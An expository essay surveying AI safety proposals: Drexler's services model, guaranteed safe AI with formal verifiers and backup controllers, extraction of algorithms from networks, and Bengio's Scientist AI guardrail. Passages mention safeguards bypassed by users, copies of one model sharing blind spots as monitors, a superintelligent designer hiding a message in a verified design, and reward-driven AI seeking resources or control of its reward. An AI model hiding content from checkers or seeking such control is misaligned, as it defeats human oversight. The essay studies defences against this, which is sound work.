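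Drexler had noticed this limit on human learning, but he thought a similar limit would apply to machines. He wrote that it was "difficult to imagine" what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. A month later, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model.

### What foundation models changed

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the services model had failed to predict foundation models. He had understood it to mean that developers would train a separate system for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. Training separate systems is extremely wasteful if a good system takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Developers instead train one general model and then fine-tune it by training it a little more on examples of a particular task.

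Barnett illustrates the difference with made-up costs. Suppose automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to create and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs the same either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion from scratch and only $1.009 trillion with the general model. Automation would then come all at once, the opposite of what Hanson expected. Barnett concluded that only a few companies could supply the general models, but that specialised versions would survive because they are cheaper to run and a service such as translation doesn't need a model that could manage a company.

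His reading is a little unfair, because Drexler had insisted that services with narrow goals could have very broad knowledge. But Drexler conceded the main point in a review four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He argued that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can quickly adapt a general model to a narrow role. He also admitted that language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his claim that an AGI agent would be more complicated than a set of services. General agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and he considered it likely that people would build them.

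Drexler thought other developments also supported his view. Language models learn an enormous amount by predicting text, without acting in the world, so learning and acting had separated even more cleanly than he expected. They can also predict what people would approve of, a capability he had asked for in 2019. He was less comfortable that a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also play the part of an AI that plots against them, even if nothing in the theory of rational agents requires it to.

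He still knew of no persuasive argument for building powerful unitary agents, and attributed the ambition to inertia, convenient anthropomorphism and bragging rights. This seems too dismissive, because a customer may want a job done without dividing it into parts or supervising each one, and will pay for an agent that makes this possible.

### Whether copies make one system or many

Barnett still gave Drexler credit for predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that the number of copies proved nothing because everyone had expected an AGI to be able to copy itself. He thought the important fact was that all the copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had the same values and memories, with no factions among them. Barnett answered that GPT-4 was a bounded service whose copies did not plan together, that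 its values could vary with the prompt, and that nobody had yet observed large groups of copies trying to coordinate. Kokotajlo expected prompts to matter less in future because companies were trying to train values into the models.

Barnett and Kokotajlo were partly addressing different questions. Barnett was mainly asking whether the copies work together towards a goal, while Kokotajlo was mainly asking whether anything would divide them if they did. Kokotajlo's question matters more for Drexler's safety case, which relies on rival services to find each other's mistakes. If two checkers each miss one dangerous molecule in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, only one in 10,000 gets past both. If the second checker is a copy of the first and misses exactly the same molecules, one in a hundred still gets through.

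Copies in different roles probably fall somewhere between these extremes. One participant in the discussion had noticed that when a user tricked GPT-4 into breaking its rules, a fresh copy could recognise the violation if it saw the output without the trick. A separate copy therefore helps with mistakes that come from the conversation, but not with those that come from training. In his review, Drexler says that developers can make models differ through further training as well as prompts, and can choose whether to let them communicate or keep memories. But fine-tuning may leave a flaw in the underlying model untouched. Models from different companies would make better checkers, at least as long as the companies don't train them on each other's output.

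### The forecasts in late 2026

By late 2026 a few companies supply the leading general models, and customers run very large numbers of instances, alone or in teams. For example, a laboratory might have several hundred instances of one model search DNA databases for new enzymes for a day, then ask biologists to examine whatever they find.

From the outside, such a search would look like one of Drexler's services, with a defined task, a time limit and a result for people to check. But the workers would all be instances of one general model, whereas Drexler in 2019 would have expected separately developed specialists. Because the instances would share their training, agreement among hundreds of them would be much weaker evidence than agreement among hundreds of independent researchers.

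Drexler was right that developers would keep training separate from use. Companies still train a model centrally, test it and release it as a version that many customers run. He was also largely right about how AI research would be automated. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research through many separate tasks under human direction, without one agent rewriting itself. But he had called agents useful products of AI development and "not necessary components" of it, and they now do a lot of that work, whether or not they are necessary.

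His forecast about general agents was less accurate. He expected them to require conceptual breakthroughs, arrive after a comprehensive range of services, and offer little that services did not. Instead, they came from the same models that provide the services, and companies compete to sell them. Dai had asked about the interval for preparing defences, and there has been almost no interval between general services and general agents. However, today's agents fall well short of the AGI that Drexler and Dai had in mind.

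Shah's prediction holds up better. General models trained on broad data have replaced many specialised systems, as the bitter lesson would suggest. But no single agent has replaced the whole collection, and businesses still give models specific roles and limited access. McCluskey's warning sign has only partly appeared. Agents now pursue goals over many steps, but those goals are mostly assigned, finite tasks.

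Ngo's objection that human-readable interfaces would be uncompetitive has not held so far. The agents in a team mostly exchange text and files that people can read, and the models handle these formats well because they learned from human writing. That could change if developers found that teams worked better when they exchanged long lists of numbers instead of words. Ngo was more accurate about the overseer. In many teams a model now divides up the work instead of a person, and the overseer is often another instance of the same general model.

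Human design is now mostly limited to the arrangement around the model, such as who may give it instructions, which accounts it can use and who reviews its work. Hand-written code inside a single agent can also do some of this. These limits need not become obsolete as handwritten evaluation did in chess, because a developer can put a stronger model in the same role without working out the limits again. Independent checking is harder to maintain as models grow, because a company that wants a critic without its own model's blind spots has to rent one from a competitor or pay to train a second foundation model.

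## Guaranteed safe AI: learned systems propose, formal checks decide

Guaranteed safe AI addresses shared blind spots by giving the final decision to a proof checker, a small program that accepts only valid formal proofs. The checker is not trained, so it cannot have learned the model's mistakes from the same data. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen co-authors set out the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

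### The three components and the guarantee

Testing alone cannot support a guarantee, because testers may miss a failure that somebody else finds later. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of ChatGPT, whose safety precautions users bypassed within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. The framework replaces the search for failures with a three-part calculation.

The AI system follows a policy, π, which gives the probability of each action given everything the system has observed and done. The world model, m, takes a state of the world and an action and returns what might happen next. The safety specification, ψ, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. For a delivery drone, ψ(π, m) could be the probability that the drone ever flies over a school. The verifier calculates this number, or a range that contains it.

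People decide in advance which values are acceptable, and the system qualifies if the verifier's result is one of them. Suppose the limit for the drone is one in a million. The drone passes if the verifier shows that the risk is at most one in two million, but it fails if the verifier can only show that the risk is at most one in a thousand, even if the true risk is zero.

A world model may also return a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities. This is useful for modelling people because it doesn't require an accurate theory of their behaviour. A car's world model could list stopping, turning and stepping into the road as things a pedestrian might do, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe in every case. But a longer list leaves the car with fewer actions that the verifier can prove safe.

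### What people write and what machines learn

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. At level 1 developers train a black-box simulator that nobody can audit. At level 2 a learned system produces candidate models of cause and effect, and people test it by checking that it gives enough weight to models scientists have already proposed. At level 3 machine learning may still write the causal models, but experts audit them fully. Level 4 adds a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, so it may leave out detail but not anything that could really happen. At level 5 the specification has to hold in every possible world, so no world model is needed.

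Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings. This may be impossible for an economy or an ecosystem. One suggestion is to have language models write the world model as a program that includes probabilities and that people could read. The main difficulty would probably be making the program's predictions accurate. Developers can also vary the rigor within one world model, for example by modeling a robot's own sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

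The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7:

| Level | Specification | What is learned | What people write or audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A panel of people judges the system's safety | Nothing | Each judgement |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | The interpretation | The wording |
| 3 | Formal rules for a few limited properties | Nothing | All the rules |
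| 4 | A logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognise some concepts | What counts as, say, a pedestrian | The formula |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI builds from smaller parts | The drafting | People audit every part |
| 6 | Formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | Nothing | All the rules, with a lot of effort |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want in any context | Left open | Left open |

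Level 3 is routine in engineering, such as a rule that a drone must stay inside a certain region. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to write, because somebody has to define harm. At level 4 a network can learn the concept from data, but then the guarantee covers only what the network recognises. A proof that a car stops at everything its network labels a stop sign would not have helped with the taped sign in Brooks's example.

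Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. For example, they may be unable to define correct recognition of a cyclist, but they can require that a self-driving car never touches one.

The scale for verifiers runs from 0, which means no quantitative guarantee, to 10. Level 1 uses improvised tests and level 2 uses standardised ones. At levels 3 to 5 a program generates the tests. At level 3 it fills in a template at random, at level 4 it adapts its questions to the system's answers, and at level 5 it also looks at the system's internal states. At levels 6 and 7 the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but nobody can tell how much it has missed when they stop it. Level 8 adds a formula for how much is left. A level 9 verifier produces an upper limit on the true probability of failure, and sometimes proves that the probability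 is zero relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires that people can read the proof.

Strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people can rely on the checker without reading the proof. A learned system can find the proof on its own, and people only need to write and understand the checker, which is a few hundred lines of code.

These scales rank designs much more by what people can check than by what they write. AI can draft a level 3 world model and a level 5 specification. That weakens the objection from history, because Sutton's examples are about knowledge that researchers put in by hand. But people still have to audit what the AI drafts, and this could become the bottleneck if world models kept getting longer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is more optimistic. It argues that developers could reuse a good specification and verification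 method for later systems, whereas they would have to repeat a full set of tests for each one.

### A controller that nobody understands

The framework's main reply to the objection is that it "remains agnostic" about how developers made the core AI. Opaque networks can produce both the answer and the proof, because the checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake. The proof could even come from a separate network that has dealt only with mathematics and computer science, and so has little knowledge of the world to misuse.

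A small example shows how little anyone has to know about the network. Suppose that a neural network steers a machine along a line, and that the machine is safe as long as its position x is between −1 and 1. At each step the network reads x and chooses a push p(x). A disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, then moves the machine a little further, so the next position is

x′ = x + p(x) + w, where |w| ≤ 0.1.

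This equation and the limit on w are the world model. The specification is that |x| ≤ 1 at every step. Now suppose that a verifier proves one fact about the network:

if |x| ≤ 1, then |x + p(x)| ≤ 0.8.

So |x′| ≤ 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The new position is also between −1 and 1, so the same argument applies to every later step. A machine that starts within the limits therefore never leaves them. The proof doesn't depend on how many layers the network has or why it outputs one push rather than another.

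The restriction also leaves the network a lot of freedom. When the machine is at 0, the network may apply any push from −0.8 to 0.8. When the machine is at 1, the network has to push it back by at least 0.2 and at most 1.8. Within those limits, training can favour speed or low fuel consumption, and a better network can replace the current one once the verifier has proved the same fact about it. The restriction comes close to the ideal of ruling out harmful behaviour and little else.

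The guarantee depends on the world model. If the real disturbance can reach 0.3, the machine could end up at 1.1. The proof would still be valid for the modeled machine, but it would not apply to the real one.

The verifier cannot try all of the infinitely many positions between −1 and 1, but it can use the network's weights to work out a limit on how fast x + p(x) changes. Suppose x + p(x) changes at most five times as fast as x. The verifier then computes x + p(x) at 201 evenly spaced positions. Every other position is within 0.005 of one of these, so its result differs by at most 0.025. If all 201 results are between −0.775 and 0.775, the fact holds everywhere. With ten variables, a grid this fine would have about 10²³ points, so verifiers for larger problems need better methods.

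Another method requires no proof about the network. Before each step, a simple program calculates x + p(x) and allows the push if the result is between −0.8 and 0.8. Otherwise it substitutes a backup push of −x/2, which brings the machine halfway back to the centre. The machine still stays within 0.9, and the check takes one addition and a comparison, however large the network is. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a UK research programme, Ammann describes systems of this kind, in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller are certified together. A car, for example, needs a backup because switching off its controller on a motorway would not be safe.

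Hand-written checks like these have survived in board games too. Even when MuZero played Go, ordinary code applied the rules and decided who had won. Replacing that code with a network would not have made MuZero play better.

The check also blocks some actions that would have been safe. On a day without wind, a push that takes the machine to 0.95 would do no harm. In this example, the check blocks the same safe actions however good the network becomes. In a more complicated setting, a more capable system might find more safe actions that nobody can prove safe. The performance lost to the check would then grow with capability, as Sutton's argument predicts.

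The check is also much harder to set up for some tasks than for others. For an AI that translates programs from one language to another, the specification requires that the new program behave the same as the old one and have no security holes of certain kinds. The world model describes the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also proposes a system for screening orders for synthetic DNA, whose world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease.

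### Learned certificates

The interval from −1 to 1 was enough for the proof about the machine because no permitted step led out of it. A function that marks out a region like this is called a barrier certificate. Its value is zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the system can never move from a state where the value is zero or more to one where it is negative. For the machine, the function 1 − |x| works. Engineers use a related certificate, the Lyapunov function, to prove that a system is stable. Its value falls until the system comes to rest, like the energy of a pendulum with friction.

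When many variables interact, finding such a function by hand may be hopeless. But a network can learn one, and checking it takes much less work than finding it. As Ammann puts it, AI does the hard work of search while "the checker stays small and trusted".

In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose certificates and, for systems that needed them, control rules. In one problem, a point moves around a plane according to known equations, and the controller can push it with limited force. The point starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The language model proposed a formula for the push and the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin.

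This left four things to prove: that the push stayed within its limits, that the starting positions lay inside the circle, that the forbidden disc lay outside it, and that the point moved inwards whenever it was on the circle. Automatic solvers, which look for a counterexample and report when none can exist, proved the first three. The fourth condition included a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time after 30 seconds. An AI agent then tried to prove it in Lean, a proof checker that many mathematicians use. Lean rejected the first two attempts because of technical errors and accepted the third.

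The system found and verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems (77%), 17 percentage points more than when the language model had only one attempt and no feedback. Of the 81, 22 required Lean because the solvers alone were not enough.

This is good evidence that a learned system can make proposals and leave the decision to a formal check. It is weaker evidence for guaranteed safe AI as a whole, because the equations of motion came with the problems and only 25 problems had five or more variables. The controllers were also short formulas, which are much easier to verify than neural networks.

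### Proof-carrying code

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, propose a stricter approach than the 2024 framework, which they also co-authored. They would mostly keep neural networks out of powerful deployed systems. Their proposal relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. The computer that receives the software checks the proof first, so its owner does not have to trust whoever wrote the program. George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis, and its early uses were modest, such as proving that a program never mixes up different types of data.

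Producing such code takes four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep people in charge of the specification, with help from AI, and leave the other three steps to AI. People would also control the proof checker. One existing checker is only 300 lines long. Eventually, powerful hardware would run only programs that have a proof.

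Tegmark and Omohundro expect that these programs "will generally not be neural networks", because networks look far too messy inside to verify. They do not expect to lose performance, writing that "the black box helps for learning, not for execution". In their view, networks are powerful because they are easy to train. A small change to a network's internal numbers makes a small change to its behaviour, so it is possible to calculate which changes would help. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance. Once training is over, they argue, a network is just one of many ways to run a computation on parallel hardware.

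The history of AI counts against this proposal more than against the 2024 framework. Stockfish's developers replaced a readable evaluation with a neural network and got a stronger program. Tegmark and Omohundro would turn such a network back into readable code and expect the code to perform as well. They could reply that the code would contain what the network had learned, whereas the old evaluation contained what chess experts believed. That is a fair answer to Sutton's complaint about human knowledge, but it assumes that what a network learns can be described in an orderly enough way to verify, and Sutton thinks the contents of a mind are too complex for that.

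In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests a way to reduce how much of a large language model needs to be verified. He thinks that the vast majority of the model's parameters, or internal numbers, store facts. Engineers could move those facts into a database and verify the much smaller part that consists of algorithms. This is a prediction. Even if it is right, a verified algorithm could still do harm by acting on a false fact.

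*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. This is another reason to expect Tegmark and Omohundro's stricter proposal to be harder, since it needs a readable version of the player, while the 2024 framework needs a readable version of the rules. Which is easier to get may vary by field.

One way to get verifiable code is to have a language model write it. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that an AI might have to be an AGI before it could turn all its know-how into code, and that by then it could be too late. For ordinary software, this approach looks far more practical than it did in 2023, because AI has become much better at programming and formal proof. But developers turned to neural networks for tasks such as translation because nobody knew how to write an ordinary program that did them as well. For those tasks, Tegmark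 and Omohundro's other suggestion is to have a second AI examine a trained network and work out the algorithm inside.

### Extracting algorithms from trained networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated this kind of extraction for very simple tasks. Its method, MIPS, trains recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory, and looks for the smallest one that does the task perfectly. MIPS then simplifies that network's weights, for example by rounding any that are within 0.01 of a whole number, and examines its memory states. If these fall into a few tight clusters, the network is in effect a machine with a few distinct states, and a table can list which state follows which. Finally, MIPS searches for a simple formula that reproduces the table and writes it out in Python.

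Tegmark was one of the researchers, and his favourite example is binary addition. The network's memory settled into four clusters, representing two bits: the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The extracted program uses the method children learn at school, taking the numbers one column at a time. It looks at the column's two digits and the carry, writes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. The researchers then used a verification language called Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, a step they had to do by hand.

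MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which looked at examples and wrote code, solved 30 but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. MIPS failed on slightly harder versions of some tasks it had solved. It could extract addition in base 2 but not base 3, and a rule for whether the last three bits contain an odd number of ones, but not the last four. Some networks were too noisy, and others stored information in continuously varying quantities, which do not form clusters.

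Transformers are harder to read because they represent many features in overlapping combinations of neurons. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building a special version, the Discrete Transformer. Each of its parts either copies a value from elsewhere in the sequence or does arithmetic on a few numbers, usually two. Training gradually makes each part's choice of inputs all or nothing. The method matched MIPS on most of the tasks they had in common and also handled continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. On binary addition, however, the extracted programs were only about 99 percent accurate, so they cannot be proved correct.

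Zhang and colleagues made their network readable by limiting what it could compute. They acknowledge that the design "trades expressivity for interpretability", which is the kind of trade Sutton warns about, and they tested it only on small models.

Work on ordinary language models has produced partial translations. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that imitate attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that set how much each word draws on the others. When they replaced a quarter of the heads in three models with these programs, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16 percent on average. The programs also fitted larger models better. Their average overlap with the real attention pattern was 69 percent in GPT-2 and 79 percent in a model with about three billion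 parameters. This is encouraging for Tegmark and Omohundro.

But the heads easiest to imitate seem to matter least. In one of the models, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. The programs also reproduce only a head's attention pattern, and the rest of the model remains a neural network.

An approximate translation can support a proof only if someone can bound its errors. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) did this for a small Transformer trained to pick the largest of several numbers. It tested 102 proof strategies and found that a more faithful understanding of the network led to tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". These are small deviations that follow no pattern, so a short proof cannot show that they cancel out.

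*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows the problem in larger models. Researchers often interpret a layer of a language model by training a simpler network to imitate it and then labelling the features that become active. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym could change most of the strongest features. This was partly because the model itself is sensitive to such changes, which altered GPT-2's predicted next word 21 percent of the time in their tests. They also produced the first formal limits on how far the simpler network can depart from the layer it imitates, and special training tightened one of these limits by about 90 percent. But they had to treat each layer separately, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

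Researchers in these cases never turned a network that could do something beyond ordinary software into a program with a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal depends on doing that, and the networks they would have to translate have meanwhile become far larger. The objection is strongest against this proposal because it requires the part of the system that gains most from scale to be readable. The 2024 framework instead requires the world model and the specification to be readable.

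### Small networks verified before use

Dalrymple described a middle course in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Developers would treat a powerful AI "kind of like uranium" and keep it inside a secure container. The AI would write software and prove that the software met certain criteria, and only the software would leave the container. Any neural networks in the software would be small and "just for doing one thing at a time", so that people could check what they did.

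The controller p(x) could be one of these networks. A huge model might train it and find a certificate for it, but the verifier would only have to check a small network with a few inputs, so verification would not have to scale with the size of the huge model.

Dalrymple would also allow neural networks inside a proof. Some equations in physics, such as the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, are short but very hard to solve. If a network proposes a solution, a program can substitute it into the equations and measure how far the solution is from satisfying them. Because the proof relies on this measured error, the network itself can be opaque.

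The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, thought it was hard to prove much about even a small network, and he could not see how a collection of narrow proofs would make society safe. The work on certificates partly answers the first doubt, at least for systems with known equations. On the second, Dalrymple replied that verification can limit what a system is able to make. For example, a superintelligent AI might design a factory that provably produces nothing but protective masks. This would avoid the much harder task of proving that a particular genetic sequence is not a virus. The masks would help in a pandemic regardless of who caused it, but each such defence needs its own specification.

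A superintelligent designer might also hide something, such as an engraved message, in a mask design that meets every requirement. Dalrymple proposes specifying the problem so tightly that it has only one right answer. After the mask's cost, weight and efficiency, the specification might list 50 tie-breakers, such as the smoothest possible shape. The AI would have to prove that its design was the single best one, so its only choice would be whether to answer.

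Dalrymple estimates that tasks with unique answers of this kind generate about 5 to 12 percent of GDP. That would be a very large market for verified AI, but in the other roughly nine-tenths of the economy, companies could use AI only with a looser guarantee or none.

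## Scientist AI: structure in the training objective

Yoshua Bengio designed Scientist AI for questions on which nobody can write a formal definition of harm. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said these include questions in any field involving people and society. He therefore aims for a trustworthy probability rather than a proof. A neural network would take a description of a harm in ordinary language and estimate how likely an action is to cause it.

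### Theories and answers

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out the original proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world, so taking away any one would prevent most of the danger. They keep the intelligence, restrict the system to answering questions, and try to train it so that it never acquires goals. The system also has no memory between questions.

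The system has two parts. A world model generates cause-and-effect theories that would explain the data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right. To represent uncertainty explicitly, the world model keeps many competing theories and weights each one, and the inference machine takes all of them into account. Bengio and colleagues say ordinary training often produces overconfidence, because a network that finds two equally good explanations can settle on one without lowering its score.

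The theories also have to explain why people write what they write. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the data, the system learns only that somebody wrote it. It assigns a separate probability to the sentence being true, and the author's motives may also explain why it was written. A language model instead learns to continue a text as a person would, sometimes with a mistake or a lie.

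### Training a network to approximate the posterior

The weight on a theory is its posterior, written P(T | D), which is the probability of theory T given data D. Bayes' rule defines it:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D).

P(D | T) is the probability of the data if the theory is true. P(T), the prior, is the theory's weight before anyone looks at the data, and it halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. P(D) is the sum of P(D | T) × P(T) over all theories, and dividing by it makes the weights add up to 1.

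Suppose there are only two theories, A and B. A is three bits shorter, so its prior is eight times as high. The data are also 1.125 times as likely under A. Since 8 × 1.125 = 9, the posteriors are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

To answer a question X, the system averages what the theories predict, using their posteriors as weights:

P(Y | X, D) = the sum over all T of P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D).

This takes a moment to calculate with two theories, but if every theory that anyone could write down were included, no computer could finish the sum or calculate P(D).

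A neural network can learn the posterior without adding everything up. One method that Bengio and colleagues suggest is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. The network writes out a theory piece by piece, and q(T) is the probability that it writes T. Each theory has a score, R(T) = P(D | T) × P(T), which does not require knowing about any other theory. In one common version, training adjusts q and a single learned number Z to reduce

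(log Z + log q(T) − log R(T))².

If this error is zero for every theory, then Z × q(T) = R(T) for all of them. Because the values of q add up to 1, Z must equal P(D) and q(T) must be the posterior. Suppose A scores 0.009 and B scores 0.001. If the network writes each theory half the time, Z would have to be 0.018 for A and 0.002 for B, so some error remains. The error disappears only when Z is 0.01 and the network writes A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent.

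The inference machine is a second network, trained on simulated cases. The first network supplies a theory, a simulation shows what would happen if the theory were true, and the second network learns to predict the result. Because the first network supplies theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities, the second network's best prediction is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Once trained, it can answer without going through the theories one by one.

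This lets Bengio answer Sutton more directly than proponents of the other structured agendas can. Both networks are general and learn their contents. The objective has a single best solution, so more computation should bring the networks closer to the correct posterior. Training can also continue on simulated cases after the supply of human text runs out, which Bengio and colleagues compare to self-play in Go.

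In Go, however, programmers supplied the rules, whereas a Scientist AI has to discover the rules of whatever it models. Bengio and colleagues concede that methods with an explicit world model have generally done worse when the model had to be learned. Researchers had tried the proposed training methods only on short, specialised theories that a fairly small network could generate, and never at the scale of the leading AI systems.

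The promise of convergence also has limits. Training can miss a good theory because the network never generates it. For a theory about a large part of the world, the score is only an estimate, because computing P(D | T) requires the inference machine. Training can therefore favor a rough theory over a correct one that takes a lot of compute to use, much as chemists use approximations for large molecules instead of solving the equations of quantum physics.

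### Averaging or caution in a guardrail

A Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail that checks another AI's proposed actions. It would estimate the probability that each action would cause harm, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit people had chosen.

Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the two theories disagree about an action. Theory A, with a weight of 0.9, gives a harm probability of 0.001. Theory B, with a weight of 0.1, gives 0.5. The average is

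0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509,

so a guardrail that uses the average permits the action. A more cautious guardrail uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory. That estimate is 0.5, so it blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues describe both approaches. They average over theories to answer questions, but they would also let a guardrail reject an action that is dangerous on only some plausible readings of a safety rule.

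The average hides how different the two outcomes could be. Suppose an agent proposes a thousand such actions, and the same theory is true for all of them. About one action does harm if A is true, and about 500 do if B is true. The averaging rule permits all thousand, and would do so until B's weight reached about 0.2. The cautious rule blocks all thousand, and nine times out of ten this means giving up about 999 harmless actions to prevent one harmful one. That would be worth doing to prevent a pandemic, but not a delayed delivery.

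A cautious guardrail also needs a cut-off for which theories count as plausible. Some far-fetched theory will predict disaster from almost any action, so a guardrail that considered every theory would block almost everything. A cut-off at a weight of 0.05 would include B, while one at 0.15 would exclude it. As long as the true theory is above the cut-off, the true risk cannot exceed the highest estimate among the theories included. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) derives risk limits of this general kind from results about how the posterior behaves as data accumulate. It leaves open how to represent harm and what to do when the probabilities are imperfect estimates.

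LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, has since changed the calculation to compare answering with staying silent. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system puts the chance at 55 percent. It then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and withholds the figure.

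*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version, in which the limit applies to the increase in the odds of harm. An answer that raised the risk from 1 percent to 30 percent would multiply the odds by about 42. Small increases can also build up. If a hundred answers each raised the odds by 10 percent and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise almost 14,000-fold. The proof therefore separately assumes that the whole series of answers stays within an acceptable limit, and the paper leaves the question of how to ensure this to later work.

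### Whether agents will outperform it

The best-known argument against AI that only answers questions is older than Bengio's proposal. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that such a "tool" will lose to agents both in use and in learning. Somebody has to read a tool's answer and act on it, which is slow and expensive when there are thousands of decisions, so its owner always has a reason to let it act directly. An agent can also choose what to look at next, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, and it can get better at making these choices.

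A learner that chooses its own experiments can need far fewer of them. Suppose a drug becomes toxic somewhere on a scale of 1,024 doses. A learner that picks which dose to test can halve the range each time and find the point in ten tests, while one that receives results in random order will typically need hundreds.

Gwern's argument about use has held up well, since companies now compete to sell agents. His argument about learning is a stronger objection to Bengio's reply to Sutton, because it implies that a tool will be less intelligent than an agent as well as less convenient.

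Bengio and colleagues answer that choosing a good experiment is itself a prediction problem. The system can estimate an experiment's information gain, or how much the result is likely to reduce uncertainty about the theories. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the uncertainty is about 0.47 bits. An experiment that would settle which theory is true has an information gain of 0.47 bits, and one for which both theories predict the same result has a gain of zero. In the drug example, testing the middle dose gains the most information, so this method would also find the answer in ten tests. It could also let a cautious guardrail block less, because a harmless test that confirmed theory A would allow the blocked action to go ahead.

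A network trained on simulated results would propose informative experiments, a guardrail would reject dangerous ones, and people would run the rest. This keeps much of the advantage of choosing which experiments to run, but is slower wherever a person has to do the work. This approach also judges experiments one at a time, whereas a physicist may spend years building an instrument that reveals nothing until it is finished. Planning a project like that is much closer to what agents do.

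### Whether knowledge requires reinforcement learning

Some critics go further and say that an AI cannot discover how the world works unless it acts in it and learns from the results by reinforcement. They are right that observation alone can mislead. If people who take a drug live longer, the drug may work, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. To find out which, somebody has to give the drug to people chosen at random.

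An AI does not have to intervene in the world itself to learn about causes. It can learn from the published results of a randomised trial just as it learns from other data, without being rewarded for what happened to the patients. It can also use the fact that causes come before their effects, and the many causal explanations that people have already written down. Knowledge of causes often depends on intervention, but that does not mean an AI needs reinforcement learning to acquire it.

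Practical skill is a harder case. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that a year or two earlier, models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and needed a lot of extra training to take useful actions. Bengio replied that his system could learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next, and then predict which action was most likely to achieve a goal.

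This should work as long as the records cover the situations that come up. But a more capable agent will try things that no earlier agent tried, and the records will contain little about the results. Laboratories and companies also don't have exact rules, like those of Go, for generating the missing cases. Bengio would retrain or fine-tune the system as new observations arrived. The strongest systems of late 2026 used reinforcement learning, so he still has to show that his approach can produce the same abilities.

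About three years before the interview, he showed a meeting of specialists a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil". He is looking for an alternative because he thinks rewarding an AI for results in the world gives it reasons to pursue things nobody asked for, such as more resources or control over the reward.

### The 2026 version and the return of agents

By 2026 Bengio was presenting his idea as a smaller change to normal practice. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) had observed that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from standard training for leading models. In the interview, Bengio said that his approach "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed". Developers could keep the same raw text, kinds of network and methods of adjusting them.

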